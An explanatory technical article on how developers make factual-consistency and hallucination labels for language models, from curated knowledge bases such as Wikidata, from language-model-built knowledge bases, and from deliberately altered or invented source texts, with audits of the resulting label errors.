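# Training labels for factual consistency from knowledge bases and invented sources

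## What a factual-consistency label says

A factual-consistency label is a judgement of whether a text supports a statement. Developers of language models need many such labels because the models often write fluent sentences that their source documents do not support. People can supply the labels, but they are slow and expensive, and they disagree. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, tried to collect judgements of news summaries from crowd workers and found the agreement too low to rely on. Zhang, Gangal and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Perturbation-Based Synthetic Data Generation in System Responses*, put the cost of a human annotation at 20 US cents and that of a machine-made training example at under one cent.

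A developer can get labels more cheaply in two ways. She can use a knowledge base, a curated store of facts, as the source and trust that it is correct. Or she can alter or write a source herself, so that she knows the right label before anyone reads the text.

A claim is a statement that someone can check, usually one sentence or one atomic fact. The source is the text or database entry the claim is checked against. The label is "supported" or "unsupported", and some data sets split the unsupported claims into those the source contradicts and those it doesn't address. *TRUE* (2022), a survey that puts eleven data sets into one format, counts both kinds as inconsistent. That makes the data sets easier to compare but hides whether an unsupported claim contradicts its source or only goes beyond it.

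A claim is factually consistent if the source supports it, whether or not the source is true. *TRUE* uses this strict definition because truth in the "real world" depends on what the judge knows and believes, while two texts can be compared as they stand. Kryściński and colleagues make the same distinction, saying that fact checking tests a claim against all available knowledge, while consistency checking tests it against one document "without guarantee that the information is true". For VitaminC, a data set in the *TRUE* collection, annotators took Wikipedia sentences from before and after a factual revision and wrote claims that one version supports and the other refutes, so the label on the same claim depends on which version is the source.

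Factuality means that a claim is true of the world. Truthfulness is a property of answers, and its usual definition comes from *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a test of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions. An answer is truthful if it asserts nothing false. A claim counts as true only if it describes the literal truth about the real world, so a statement that holds only within astrology is false. A model that replies "No comment" to every question is perfectly truthful by this definition, so *TruthfulQA* also scores whether answers are informative. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) similarly notes that refusals prevent hallucinated content but add no knowledge. Usage of "truthfulness" is not settled, and *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) also applies the term to agreement with a context, even a fictional one.

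### Consistent and false, true and unsupported

Wikidata, a public knowledge base that volunteers maintain, stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Super Mario, country of origin, Japan). A short passage could give the country as Japan, and someone could change it to Italy in a copy. Pairing each passage with two claims, one that the country is Japan and one that it is Italy, covers every combination of whether a claim is consistent with its passage and whether it is true.

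| | Claim is true | Claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Source supports the claim** | Passage with Japan; claim: "Super Mario comes from Japan" | Passage with Italy; claim: "Super Mario comes from Italy" |
| **Source does not support the claim** | Passage with Italy; claim: "Super Mario comes from Japan" | Passage with Japan; claim: "Super Mario comes from Italy" |

A consistency label gives the row. It does not give the column.

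Such mismatches also occur without any tampering. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) trained a model, GopherCite, to answer questions with a verbatim quotation from a web page. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan, and raters marked the answer as supported. On TruthfulQA, raters found 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported but only 22.2% truthful and informative, compared with 21.2% for the model before this training. The share of truthful answers, informative or not, fell from 31.0% to 22.4%, so training the model to support its answers did not make them more truthful on this test. TruthfulQA is a harsh test for such a system because few web pages explicitly deny claims like the one about Red Bull, and the gap between support and truth is probably smaller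 on ordinary questions.

Summarisation models sometimes add claims that are true but unsupported by the source. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) discusses a news article about the choice of a candidate for mayor of London. One model's summary correctly dated the election to 2016, as did the journalist's own summary, although the date appears nowhere in the article. "Unsupported" is a good stand-in for "false" only if such correct additions are rare. In the summaries that Maynez and colleagues examined, over 90% of the additions from outside the article were wrong, so the stand-in worked well. But those systems were weak by later standards, and the pretrained ones already had the highest share of correct additions. Treating unsupported claims as false will presumably penalise more true statements from models that have learned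 more facts.

### Hallucination against the source and against the world

The word "hallucination" covers both kinds of failure. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes factuality hallucination, which conflicts with world knowledge, from faithfulness hallucination, which departs from the material in the prompt. Maynez and colleagues consider only the source document and divide errors by origin into intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent material in the document, and extrinsic hallucinations, which add material not found in it.

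Bang and colleagues define hallucination as output that conflicts with the model's input or its training data, whether or not the output is factually correct. In one of their examples, a document places the 2024 Olympics on Mars, the user asks where the games took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris. This true answer is a hallucination because it contradicts the document. If a model whose training data end in September 2023 names Tokyo as the host of the latest summer games, they do not count the outdated answer as a hallucination, because it agrees with everything the model could have learned.

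Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) try to fit all these usages into one formula in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*. An evaluator first picks a reference world W, which may be a document, a database or the real world, and a policy P for settling conflicts between sources of information. A truth function T then assigns "true", "false" or "unknown" to each claim c in an answer to the input x. The answer contains a hallucination if T(x, c) = false for at least one claim. So "Japan" is a hallucination if W is the Italian passage, and "Italy" is one if W is the real world.

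The formula is useful mainly because it makes the choice of W explicit. It also reveals a disagreement about claims that the reference does not cover. Liu and colleagues do not count a claim with the value "unknown" as a hallucination, whereas Maynez and colleagues count any unsupported span as one, and *TRUE* labels such a claim "inconsistent". The meaning of a reported fall in hallucinations therefore depends on the reference and on how claims outside it are labelled.

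### Three labels from one fact

To make a label from the knowledge base, the developer uses the triple as the source. "Super Mario comes from Japan" matches it and receives "supported"; "Super Mario comes from Italy" receives "contradicted". She has not looked into the game's history and believes the label because she trusts Wikidata. If training needs running text, a language model can write the passage. For *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*, Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected about 30,000 Wikidata triples, had GPT-4o write passages and questions from a selection of them, and kept the object of each triple as the correct answer. If a Wikidata entry is wrong, the label is still right about consistency and wrong only as a label of truth, which is how developers often want to read it.

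Labels for an altered source don't require such trust. The developer replaces "Japan" with "Italy" in a real article, which then supports the claim "Super Mario comes from Italy" and contradicts the claim that he comes from Japan. She believes these labels because she chose "Italy" before the altered text existed. Si and colleagues instead change the triple before the passage is written. GPT-4o proposes a similar real entity, then writes a passage based on the false triple. Half of their 10,000 training examples use these passages, which are called counterfactual contexts because they contradict what the model learned in pretraining.

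To make a written source, a dataset builder can invent a game instead of using a real one like Super Mario. She might call it *Marsh Lantern*, decide that it comes from Portugal, and have a language model write a short magazine piece about it. "*Marsh Lantern* comes from Portugal" is then supported, "*Marsh Lantern* comes from Norway" is contradicted, and "*Marsh Lantern* sold a million copies" is unsupported if the piece has no sales figures. Here too, the label comes before the text. None of these claims is true in the real world, because the game doesn't exist. This is useful because a model judging the claims has no parametric knowledge of *Marsh Lantern*, meaning nothing in its weights to recall, so it has to use the piece to answer correctly unless it makes a lucky guess.

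A label chosen before the text is written is correct only if the text turns out as planned. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rewrite chatbot answers into one version faithful to the source and one hallucinated version, and later had people check a sample based on 100 original answers. Only 51% of the rewrites meant to be faithful were faithful, only slightly better than the 41% of the original answers. Of the rewrites meant to be hallucinated, 5% were faithful. GPT-4 was much better at adding hallucinations than at removing them, so the "supported" labels were far less reliable than the "unsupported" ones.

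### What developers do with a label

The most direct use of these labels is to train a checker, a model that takes a source and a claim and outputs a label. Kryściński and colleagues built one from BERT, a small pretrained language model, and trained it on about a million pairs, each made up of a news article and a sentence. Roughly half of the sentences were faithful to their articles, and the rest contained a deliberate error, such as a swapped name. A trained checker can label new text, including another model's answers.

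That other model is the generator, whose hallucinations the developer wants to reduce, and the developer can use labels to choose what it learns from. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer gives a pretrained model prompts together with good answers and adjusts its weights to make each successive word of the answer more probable. The developer includes answers labeled as supported in the training set and leaves out the rest. Menick and colleagues fine-tuned GopherCite in this way, using only answers that raters had judged both plausible and supported.

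Preference training uses the rejected answers too. The developer supplies a better and a worse answer to the same prompt, and training raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model directly on these pairs, while other methods first train a reward model, a separate network that predicts which answer people would prefer. When the prompt contains the Italian passage, "Italy" is the better answer and "Japan" the worse.

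In reinforcement learning, the generator learns from its own answers instead of copying a model answer. A rule or a reward model scores each answer, and the update makes high-scoring answers more probable. The score comes from the label or from a comparison with the known answer. Si and colleagues give 1 point if the short answer exactly matches the expected entity and 0 otherwise. They give further points for the format and for a longer answer from which the model can recover the same entity.

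Their method is a variant of GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares answers within a group. In its standard form the advantage of answer i, the number that decides how strongly the update favours it, is

A_i = (r_i − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r),

where r is the list of rewards in the group. Suppose the model reads the Italian passage and writes four answers, "Italy" once and "Japan" three times. Counting only the exact-match points, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. "Italy" gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each "Japan" about −0.58. Had all four answers been "Italy", every advantage would be zero and this reward would have nothing to teach. The arithmetic contains no term for the truth, so a model that insists on Japan loses.

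### In the prompt or in the training text

Whether a developer should want that outcome depends on where the invented source appears. Many deployed systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search component finds documents relevant to a question and places them in the prompt, and the model answers from them. GopherCite did this with Google Search. Training with an invented source in the prompt gives the model practice at using documents this way, for instance at answering from the passage even when it contradicts what the model learned earlier.

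The same passage can also be the text that the model is trained to produce. Training then raises the probability of the words "Super Mario originated in Italy", and the model may later repeat them when no source is provided. A developer who only meant to teach careful reading would teach the model a falsehood by accident. Some developers do this on purpose when they train models on invented documents.

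The separation is imperfect, because training still rewards the answer "Italy" even when the prompt contains the invented source. To check for damage, Si and colleagues asked their trained models about common facts without any passage, and found that factual accuracy was about the same as before training. This is reassuring about general knowledge, but the questions came from a different data set and did not target the facts that the training passages had changed. A model that had learned to place Super Mario in Italy, even without the passage, could still have passed.

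## Labels drawn from a curated knowledge base

A developer can turn the entries in a knowledge base into questions whose answers she already knows. The model's answers are then short, and a simple program can mark them. She can also let the model write freely and look up each statement afterwards. This works for whole paragraphs, but a model has to judge the statements.

### From a triple to a marked answer

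To make a question from the triple (Super Mario, country of origin, Japan), the developer writes a template for the relation, such as "In which country did [subject] originate?", and fills in the subject. The correct answers are the object, Japan, and its aliases, which are other names the knowledge base stores for the same entity, such as "Nippon". The model answers with no source in the prompt, and a program compares its answer with these names. Usually the program first converts both to lowercase and removes punctuation and articles, so that "the Netherlands" matches "Netherlands".

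In symbols, let K be the knowledge base, s the subject, p the relation and A(o) the set of names for an object o. An answer a to the question about s and p receives the label "supported" if

norm(a) ∈ { norm(n) : n ∈ A(o) and (s, p, o) ∈ K },

where norm is the clean-up step. If K lists several objects for the same subject and relation, the names of all of them count as right.

One template serves every triple with the same relation, so producing a thousand labelled questions takes little more work than producing one. The widely used data set EntityQuestions consists of such questions. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) built most of the questions in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* from Wikidata triples, with templates that ask for one person who received a certain award between two given years. They changed the range of years to control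 whether a question had one, two, four or six right answers.

Comparing strings mislabels some answers. An exact match rejects "It comes from Japan", while a search for the name anywhere in the answer accepts "Not Japan but Italy". A refusal also fails to match, so a developer who wants to treat "I don't know" differently from "Italy" needs a third label. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, used a language model to sort the answers to most of a 1,400-question test into correct, wrong and refused, and estimated from a manual check that this judge misclassified 0.1–0.2% of them. If that estimate is right, the judge introduces much less error than the knowledge base does, though it takes more compute than comparing strings.

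### From an answer to atomic facts

A model's biography of a scientist may contain thirty statements, some true and some false, so a single label for the whole text would not be very informative. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to label each statement separately, and many later systems follow it. First, a language model splits the text into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information. "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, won the Nobel Prize in Physics" becomes three atomic facts: her place of birth, her year of birth and the prize. For each fact, a search component picks the most relevant passages from the person's Wikipedia article. A language model then decides whether those passages support the fact.

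The score of an answer y is the share of supported facts,

f(y) = (1 / |A_y|) · Σ 1[C supports a], summed over all a in A_y,

where A_y is the set of atomic facts in y, C is the knowledge source and 1[·] equals 1 if the statement in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. If Wikipedia supports two of the three facts about Curie, the answer scores 0.67. A model's score is the average over the prompts that it responds to, so refusals drop out, and leaving things out costs nothing. A developer can use the share as a reward in training or keep the separate labels.

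Human checkers found support for only 58% of the atomic facts in ChatGPT's biographies. The best automatic versions of this check came within 2 percentage points of the human scores on average, but mistakes in opposite directions cancel out in an average. If the automatic judge accepts ten unsupported facts and rejects ten supported ones, the average is exactly right even though twenty labels are wrong. These errors hardly matter when comparing two models, but they do matter when training on the individual labels.

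Other projects used the same kinds of sources to build fixed collections of labelled claims. For *FEVER* (2018), Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues had annotators write claims by altering Wikipedia sentences. Annotators then labelled each claim as supported, refuted or "not enough info" without seeing which sentence it came from. In *R2VC*, Dixit and Pandey (2026) tested a fact-checking system on the collection, which they report has 185,445 claims. For *FactCHD*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2024) drew on text and on knowledge graphs, another name for knowledge bases made of triples. They had ChatGPT write questions with factual and non-factual answers, and supplied a chain of evidence for each label. Some questions depend on one fact, and others require combining or comparing several.

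### False claims and missing facts

A checker needs to learn from both true and false claims, but knowledge bases store almost only true statements. Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023), in *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases*, call the lack of good negative examples a major hurdle for machine learning on such data. The common workaround is to swap the object of a triple for another of the same kind, such as Italy for Japan. The kinds must match because a checker could reject "Super Mario comes from Tuesday" without consulting any source.

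Sometimes the swap produces a true statement. Razniewski and colleagues describe a small example knowledge base that lists only Polish citizenship for Marie Curie. A program that swaps Poland for France would write "Marie Curie was a citizen of France" and label it false, but she was a French citizen and the knowledge base lacks that entry. Anyone who makes negative triples therefore has to decide what a missing entry means.

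Let Kⁱ be an ideal knowledge base that contains every true statement about some domain. Under the closed-world assumption, every statement missing from the real base K is false, so if (s, p, o) ∉ K, then (s, p, o) ∉ Kⁱ. Under the open-world assumption, K alone doesn't determine whether a missing statement is true or false. The local-completeness assumption lies between the two. If K lists at least one object for a subject and relation, it is assumed to list them all. If K lists none, the missing statements may be true or false. This is also called the partial completeness assumption or the local closed-world assumption.

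| Claim about Marie Curie | Entry in the example base | Closed world | Open world | Local completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She was a Polish citizen | Present | True | True | True |
| She was a French citizen | Only Polish citizenship | False | Unknown | False |
| She owned a cat | No pets of any kind | False | Unknown | Unknown |

The open-world assumption is the safest, but it never produces the label "false", so it can't supply negative examples. The closed-world assumption suits a payroll database better than an encyclopedic one. Most developers who need negatives will use something like local completeness, which still mislabels Curie's French citizenship.

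*From Data Fusion to Knowledge Fusion* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2014) checked 1.6 billion triples that programs had extracted from web pages against Freebase, a knowledge base whose triples people had verified. A triple was labeled true if Freebase contained it and false if Freebase had only other objects for that subject and relation. If Freebase had no object for them, the triple was set aside. This method labeled 650 million triples, or 40%, with 200 million labeled true and 450 million labeled false. The false labels all relied on the assumption that if Freebase lists any object for a subject and relation, it lists every correct one.

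Dong and colleagues say that the assumption holds for relations with a single value, such as date of birth, and fails for others. Freebase often lists only part of a film's cast, for instance, so a correctly extracted actor can count as an error. They used the rule anyway because most relations in their data had only one or two true values. That is a reasonable defence for a large statistical comparison, but a weak one for training on film casts.

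Suppose five people founded a museum and the knowledge base lists three of them. Razniewski and colleagues define recall as the number of matching statements in K divided by the number in Kⁱ, so recall here is 3/5, or 60%. A model that knows all five founders and names one at random is always right, yet the match test marks it wrong 40% of the time. A model that knows only one of the listed founders is always marked right. If the developer builds preference pairs from these labels, a real founder can end up as the worse answer. If she makes negatives by swapping objects, she may draw one of the two missing founders and label a true claim "contradicted".

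Some of these gaps can be found in advance. A page sometimes states a total that can be compared with the base. If a biography says that a scientist supervised eight doctoral students and the base lists eight, the list is complete and any other name is a safe negative. Razniewski and colleagues also describe a method that predicts completeness by combining weak signals, such as whether the subject is popular and whether the list has stopped growing. It reached F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of 90–100% on nine of ten relations. The exception was spouses, because it was still hard to predict whether someone had been married more times than the base recorded.

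### An audit of obscure Wikidata questions

Incomplete lists are only one source of wrong labels, and Li's test shows the others in unusual detail. The test estimates the size of language models whose size is undisclosed from the number of obscure facts they can recall. Its questions fall into seven tiers of difficulty, and 557 of the questions, mostly about founding years, come from Wikidata. After a first round of testing, Li compared the Wikidata questions with Wikipedia and other web pages. Li describes all 557 as belonging to the three hardest tiers, but the paper's breakdown puts only 341 there. The paper is a company preprint, and Li reports that a coding agent carried out the experiments, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

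The audit led to 119 changes. Li rewrote 64 questions to make clear which entity they meant, replaced 51, and corrected the answers to four. By this count, unclear questions were far more common than wrong facts in Wikidata. But nearly all the audited questions in the hardest tiers asked for founding years, which turned out to be among Wikidata's most reliable entries.

Other relations did worse. To find replacements, Li drew new candidates from a wider range of relations and checked about 120 of them on the web. The pass rates in the table come from these candidates, not from the 557 original questions.

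| Type of fact in Wikidata | Share that passed the web check |
|---|---|
| Body of water a river flows into | 100% |
| Founding year | about 95% |
| Country of a cape, island, lake or mountain | 75–100% |
| Director of a film | 67–100% |
| Founder of an organisation | 75% |
| Creator of a sculpture | about 70% |
| Creator of a painting | about 70%, but nearly every title was ambiguous |
| Screenwriter | 50% |
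| Headquarters | 25% |
| What something is named after | mixed |

The 120 checks cover ten types, so each rate is based on about a dozen cases on average. Three passes out of twelve would give a rate of 25%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 53%. The difference between rivers and headquarters is large enough to hold despite this uncertainty, but the order of the types in the middle of the table is not very reliable.

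The candidates were also a biased sample. Li had six reference models answer them before the web check, and a question goes in the hardest tier if even the strongest model fails to give the listed answer. A wrong Wikidata entry causes this failure, so the rates probably understate how reliable Wikidata is overall, even for obscure entities. Any developer who keeps only the questions her model fails will collect wrong entries in the same way.

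Choosing relations by their past reliability seems to work. In one of Li's rounds with eleven types of fact, 18 of 28 checked candidates passed. In two later rounds restricted to the most reliable types, 11 of 12 and 18 of 18 passed. The restriction reduces variety, however, since a model trained on rivers and founding years gets practice recalling very few kinds of fact.

### Errors and their remedies

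Some entries are wrong. Wikidata gave 2015 as the founding year of Makran Medical College, whereas Wikipedia gives 2017. Others record a true fact under the wrong relation. Wikidata listed Susse Frères, the foundry that cast the bronze, as the "creator" of Giacometti's sculpture *L'Homme qui marche I*, so a model that answered "Giacometti" would have been marked wrong. The developer can also introduce errors. Wikidata had the correct founding year for the George Eastman Museum, 1947, but Li's program had picked up 1905, the year of the building.

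A second, independent source catches many of these errors, and it is most worth paying for on relations whose labels have often been wrong. Rerunning the models after a correction is also worthwhile. When Li corrected the wrong answers, those questions dropped from the hardest tier to the fifth, because models that had been marked wrong for giving the right answer now got credit for it.

Some entries were once correct but have since become outdated. Wikidata still listed Los Gatos as the headquarters of Roku, a streaming company, although Roku had moved to San Jose in 2019. About three quarters of the headquarters entries that Li checked were out of date. The simplest remedy is to avoid relations that change. A developer who needs them can include a date in the question, as in "Where was Roku's headquarters in 2018?", so that the answer stays the same. This requires knowing when the entry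 was valid, which many entries don't record.

A question can be ambiguous even when the knowledge base entry is correct, because different entities can share a name. "In what year was Putnam founded?" could refer to a town in Connecticut or to a county, and Wikidata's year is right for only one of them. About 12% of the Wikidata questions in Li's hardest tiers had a bare, ambiguous name. Li added a detail from another field of the entry that doesn't reveal the answer, as in "the town of Putnam in Connecticut". A program can find many of the remaining cases by searching for other entities of the same type with the same name. This approach failed for old religious paintings, because dozens of painters made a "Madonna and Child", and Li concluded that obscure paintings were essentially unusable.

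A contested fact is harder to handle because no better entry exists. Loaita Cay is one of the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea. Wikidata listed it under Vietnam, but China and the Philippines also claim it. Labeling Vietnam as "supported" and China as "contradicted" would train a model to take a side, probably without the developer noticing. Li dropped the question. A developer could also change the claim to "Vietnam claims Loaita Cay", which all three governments could accept as a description.

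Questions with several correct answers can lead to wrong labels even if each listed answer is right. The Cinémathèque de Tanger, a cinema in Morocco, had three founders, but the answer key for "Who founded it?" may list only one. Li instructed the judge to give credit for any co-founder. That helps if the judge knows who the co-founders were, which is doubtful for obscure organisations.

Wang and colleagues completed the lists, a more thorough approach. They chose domains where it is possible to list every answer, such as the winners of an award, and used automatic filters to remove 92.4% of the data they had collected. Ten experts then checked what was left, removed 19.05% of the remaining subjects and filled in missing answers. The resulting lists are probably about as good as such lists get, but producing them now takes considerable expert work.

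Disagreement among a strong model's repeated answers to the same question is an unreliable reason to distrust an entry, although this check would take fewer resources. Wang and colleagues found that as the number of correct answers to a question rose from one to six, the accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 48.0% to 61.7%. Over the same range, a confidence score based on the agreement between its repeated answers fell from 51.3% to 35.9%, because the model was spreading its answers over several correct ones.

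An alias match fails when the model uses a name that isn't on the list. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) gives the example of "Île-de-France" and "Île-de-France region", which a program that compares spellings treats as two places. In the paper's own knowledge base, the United States has 128 names. Longer lists of aliases reduce the number of right answers marked wrong, but they also cause some wrong answers to be marked right. Hu and colleagues checked 100 cases in which their system had attached a new name to an existing entity, and in nine of them the name belonged to a different entity. For training, a judge model that is given the answer and a moderate list of aliases is probably the better compromise.

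Retrieving the wrong entity is mainly a problem when checking atomic facts, because the judge needs a passage and the search component may fetch one about a namesake. Dong and colleagues had an early version of this problem when their programs attached facts about the Broadway show *Les Misérables* to the novel. In a sample of 25 false triples, 44% involved confusion between entities, and only 4% came from web pages that contained the false statement. Far more of the errors therefore came from misreading the pages than from false statements on them.

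Dixit and Pandey found the same weakness in a much newer system. It retrieves Wikipedia paragraphs, then a language model proposes verdicts and a second model selects among them. They sorted 250 of its errors by hand. Retrieval failures were the largest group, and most of these involved a page about the wrong entity. The system was more confident in these errors than in any other kind, because a passage about a namesake can closely match a claim. A developer who discards low-confidence labels would keep many of the wrong ones.

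The natural remedy is to identify the intended entity before searching. A question made from a triple can include the entity's Wikidata identifier, which points to the right article, and *FActScore* searches only the article about the person in the prompt. That restriction does not help when a sentence is about someone else whom the biography mentions in passing. For such cases, Hu and colleagues give each entity a short description and have a language model choose among the candidates. Of 100 cases in which their system matched a name to an existing entity with the same name, 98 were correct.

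### A knowledge base written by a language model

Hu and colleagues used this procedure to build GPTKB 2.0, a knowledge base with no outside source. They began with one entity, the engineer Vannevar Bush, and asked GPT-5.1 for facts about him. Then they asked for facts about the entities in its answers, and so on. After 70 days and just under $7,000 in fees, they had 38.4 million triples about 1.6 million entities. In a sample of 1,000 entities, 36.8% were missing from Wikidata.

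People who compared 200 of the triples with web pages found 94.5% true and 2.0% false, and considered the rest plausible or implausible. A language model with web search judged 1,000 triples and found 92.8% true and 0.5% false. Because people checked only 200 triples, their 94.5% figure is uncertain by about three percentage points either way. It is higher than many of the rates in Li's audit, but the comparison is unfair to Wikidata because Li checked obscure candidates that language models had often failed to answer.

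GPTKB 2.0 might be precise enough to pass as a curated knowledge base, but it lacks the references and updates that make people trust one. A developer who doubts a triple has no source to check, and the contents stay fixed at what GPT-5.1 had learned in training. Some errors are easy to spot. For example, it lists 30 members of the eurozone, which has 21. Hu and colleagues say that it is not a gold standard and describe it as an approximation of the model's "factual beliefs".

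For labelling, the origin of a knowledge base's errors matters more than their number. A label from GPTKB 2.0 shows whether a claim agrees with GPT-5.1. If the generator learned from similar web text, it will share some of that model's misconceptions, and those will be labelled correct. Wikidata's errors also reach language models through their training data, but an outdated headquarters entry has a good chance of conflicting with newer text. I expect GPTKB 2.0 to be more useful as a supply of claims to check than as the source to check them against.

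The main reason to use it is that it covers entities Wikidata lacks, but it is somewhat less reliable on those entities. Human checkers confirmed that 96.0% of the entities in the general sample exist, compared with only 90.5% of those missing from Wikidata. They found no evidence at all for 4.6% of the missing entities.

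## Labels made by altering a real text

A developer can edit either the claim or the source it is checked against. If an article places Super Mario in Japan, she can change the claim to Italy, which gives a checker an example of a false statement next to a genuine source. She can also keep the question and change the article so that the right answer becomes Italy. Developers mostly use these counterfactual contexts to test or train generators.

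### Changing the claim

The standard early example is FactCC, a checker that Kryściński and colleagues trained in 2020 and that later papers still use for comparison. They found that the summarisation systems of the time mostly got names, numbers and pronouns wrong, and then wrote rules that produce such errors.

For each news article, a program picks one sentence at random and labels it "supported", since an article supports its own sentences. It translates the sentence into another language and back to get a paraphrase, which it also labels "supported". Then it applies each error rule to the original and to the paraphrase, and labels the results "unsupported".

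| Rule | Before | After | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "some 200 badges his department has handed out" | "about 200 badges issued by his department" | Supported |
| Negation | "Snow was predicted" | "Snow wasn't predicted" | Unsupported |
| Pronoun swap | "his estranged wife" | "your estranged wife" | Unsupported |
| Name swap | "Charlton coach Guy Luzon" | "Charlton coach Bordeaux" | Unsupported |
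| Number swap | "the $12.6million lien" | "the $3.45million lien" | Unsupported |
| Noise | "Snow was predicted" | "Snow was was predicted" | Unchanged |

The replacement names and numbers come from the same article. The program puts people, places and institutions in one group, so it can replace a football coach's name with the name of a city.

Kryściński and colleagues tested FactCC on 503 sentences that real systems had generated about CNN and Daily Mail articles, and labelled these sentences themselves. For comparison, they trained the same small model on FEVER and on MNLI. MNLI is a human-labelled collection for natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text follows from another. FactCC reached a balanced accuracy of 72.7%, while the other two got 52.1% and 51.4%, barely better than guessing. On XSum, a collection of BBC articles with heavily reworded one-sentence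 summaries, the model trained on MNLI did better than FactCC, scoring 59.9% against 54.1%.

The rules change one sentence at a time, so none condenses several sentences into one, as an XSum summary does. Most of the errors FactCC missed were violations of common sense that a person would spot at once. It also had trouble with the order of events and with what a pronoun refers to. No rule reliably produced errors of these kinds, so FactCC had little chance to learn to detect them.

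The program that alters a text can record where it made the change as well as the label. Kryściński and colleagues used these positions to train a second version of their model that highlights the suspect words. Annotators who saw the highlights worked 21% faster, and their agreement rose from 0.16 to 0.25, which is still low on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Changing the source

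Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, worked out a general procedure for editing sources. It starts from a question q, an answer a and a passage c that contains the answer. A named-entity recogniser, a program that finds names, dates and numbers and sorts them by type, checks that a is a person, date, number, organisation or place. The program then picks a substitute a′ and puts it wherever a occurs in the passage:

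(q, a, c) → (q, a′, c′).

In one example, a passage says that the United States declared war on Germany in 1917. The edit replaces "Germany" with "Taiwan", which becomes the correct answer to the question of whom the United States fought.

The program can choose the substitute in several ways. In a passage where Saint Peter guards the gates of heaven, it can replace him with another person from the answers in the same data set, such as the fashion designer Mary Quant, or with a person of a chosen popularity from Wikidata, such as John Wayne. It can also use an entity of the wrong type, such as the United Nations. Or it can use an alias, "Simon Peter", which changes the wording but not the fact.

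Longpre and colleagues wanted to know whether models read the passage or recall an answer, and an altered passage separates the two. They took questions that a model had answered correctly with the original passage and asked them again with the altered one. If p_o is the share of replies with the original answer and p_s the share with the substitute, the memorisation ratio is

M_R = p_o / (p_o + p_s).

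A model that gives the old answer 20 times, the new one 60 times and something else 20 times has a ratio of 25%. On questions that resembled the training data, the ratio rose from under 15% for a model with 60 million parameters to at least 50% for one with 11 billion, presumably because larger models had memorised more answers. Training on altered passages brought the ratio close to zero.

In January 2024, *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (2024) called entity substitution the most popular way to test models on conflicting knowledge. Most users need only part of the procedure. For example, *Mitigating Knowledge Conflicts in Language Model-Driven Question Answering* (2024) replaces an answer only with another of the same type, because this makes reasonable answers easier to expect.

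In April 2026, Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Faithfulness-QA*, applied the same idea on a larger scale, this time with training as the main purpose. They started from 174,640 questions in SQuAD and TriviaQA, two older collections in which each question comes with a text that should contain the answer. They also ran a recogniser over the SQuAD passages and collected a bank of 76,953 names, dates and numbers in eight types. For each question, their program does the following:

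1. It looks in the passage for a recognised name that matches the answer. An exact match is best. Failing that, it accepts a name that contains the answer or is part of it, and then a name that overlaps the answer's position by at least half.
2. It draws a replacement of the same type from the bank, up to five times, until it finds one between 0.3 and 3 times as long as the original.
3. It replaces the matched name everywhere in the passage, ignoring capital letters, and records the replacement as the new answer.
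4. It discards the example if the new name is missing from the altered passage, was already in the original or has fewer than two characters. It also discards passages that didn't change, that have fewer than 50 characters or that contained the old name more than ten times.

This produced 99,094 examples, a yield of 56.7%. The program took about five and a half hours on an ordinary processor, so the examples cost almost nothing to produce.

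| Reason for discarding an example | Number | Share of discards |
|---|---|---|
| No recognised name matches the answer | 48,412 | 64.0% |
| No passage available | 13,272 | 17.6% |
| No replacement found | 12,064 | 16.0% |
| Answer too short | 777 | 1.0% |
| Answer not in the passage | 626 | 0.8% |
| New name already in the passage | 237 | 0.3% |
| Old name occurs too often | 158 | 0.2% |

Ju and colleagues describe the third reason as "no replacement in bank", but the bank has more than 1,400 entries for even the rarest type. In their algorithm, this happens when five draws fail to produce a name of suitable length, so more draws would probably find replacements in many of these cases. The largest loss is harder to avoid because answers that are descriptions, common nouns or "yes" and "no" have no name to swap. A model trained on this data would therefore only practise on questions about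 who, where, when and how many.

Ju and colleagues left training a model on the data to future work, and no later paper appears to have done it. It is therefore unknown whether the examples make a generator more faithful to its sources.

### Whether the label is right by construction

The advantage of all these methods is that the developer knows the label because she made the edit. As support, Ju and colleagues report that 200 randomly chosen altered examples all passed four automatic checks. The checks test whether the new name is in the passage, the old name is gone, the passage changed at all, and its length stayed between half and double the original.

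The perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems, because the program had already discarded every passage that lacked the new name or hadn't changed, and replacing a name everywhere nearly always removes it. The score mostly confirms that the code ran as intended. It doesn't show whether someone who reads the altered passage would give the recorded answer. All 200 examples also came from SQuAD, so the audit didn't cover the half of the data set that comes from TriviaQA.

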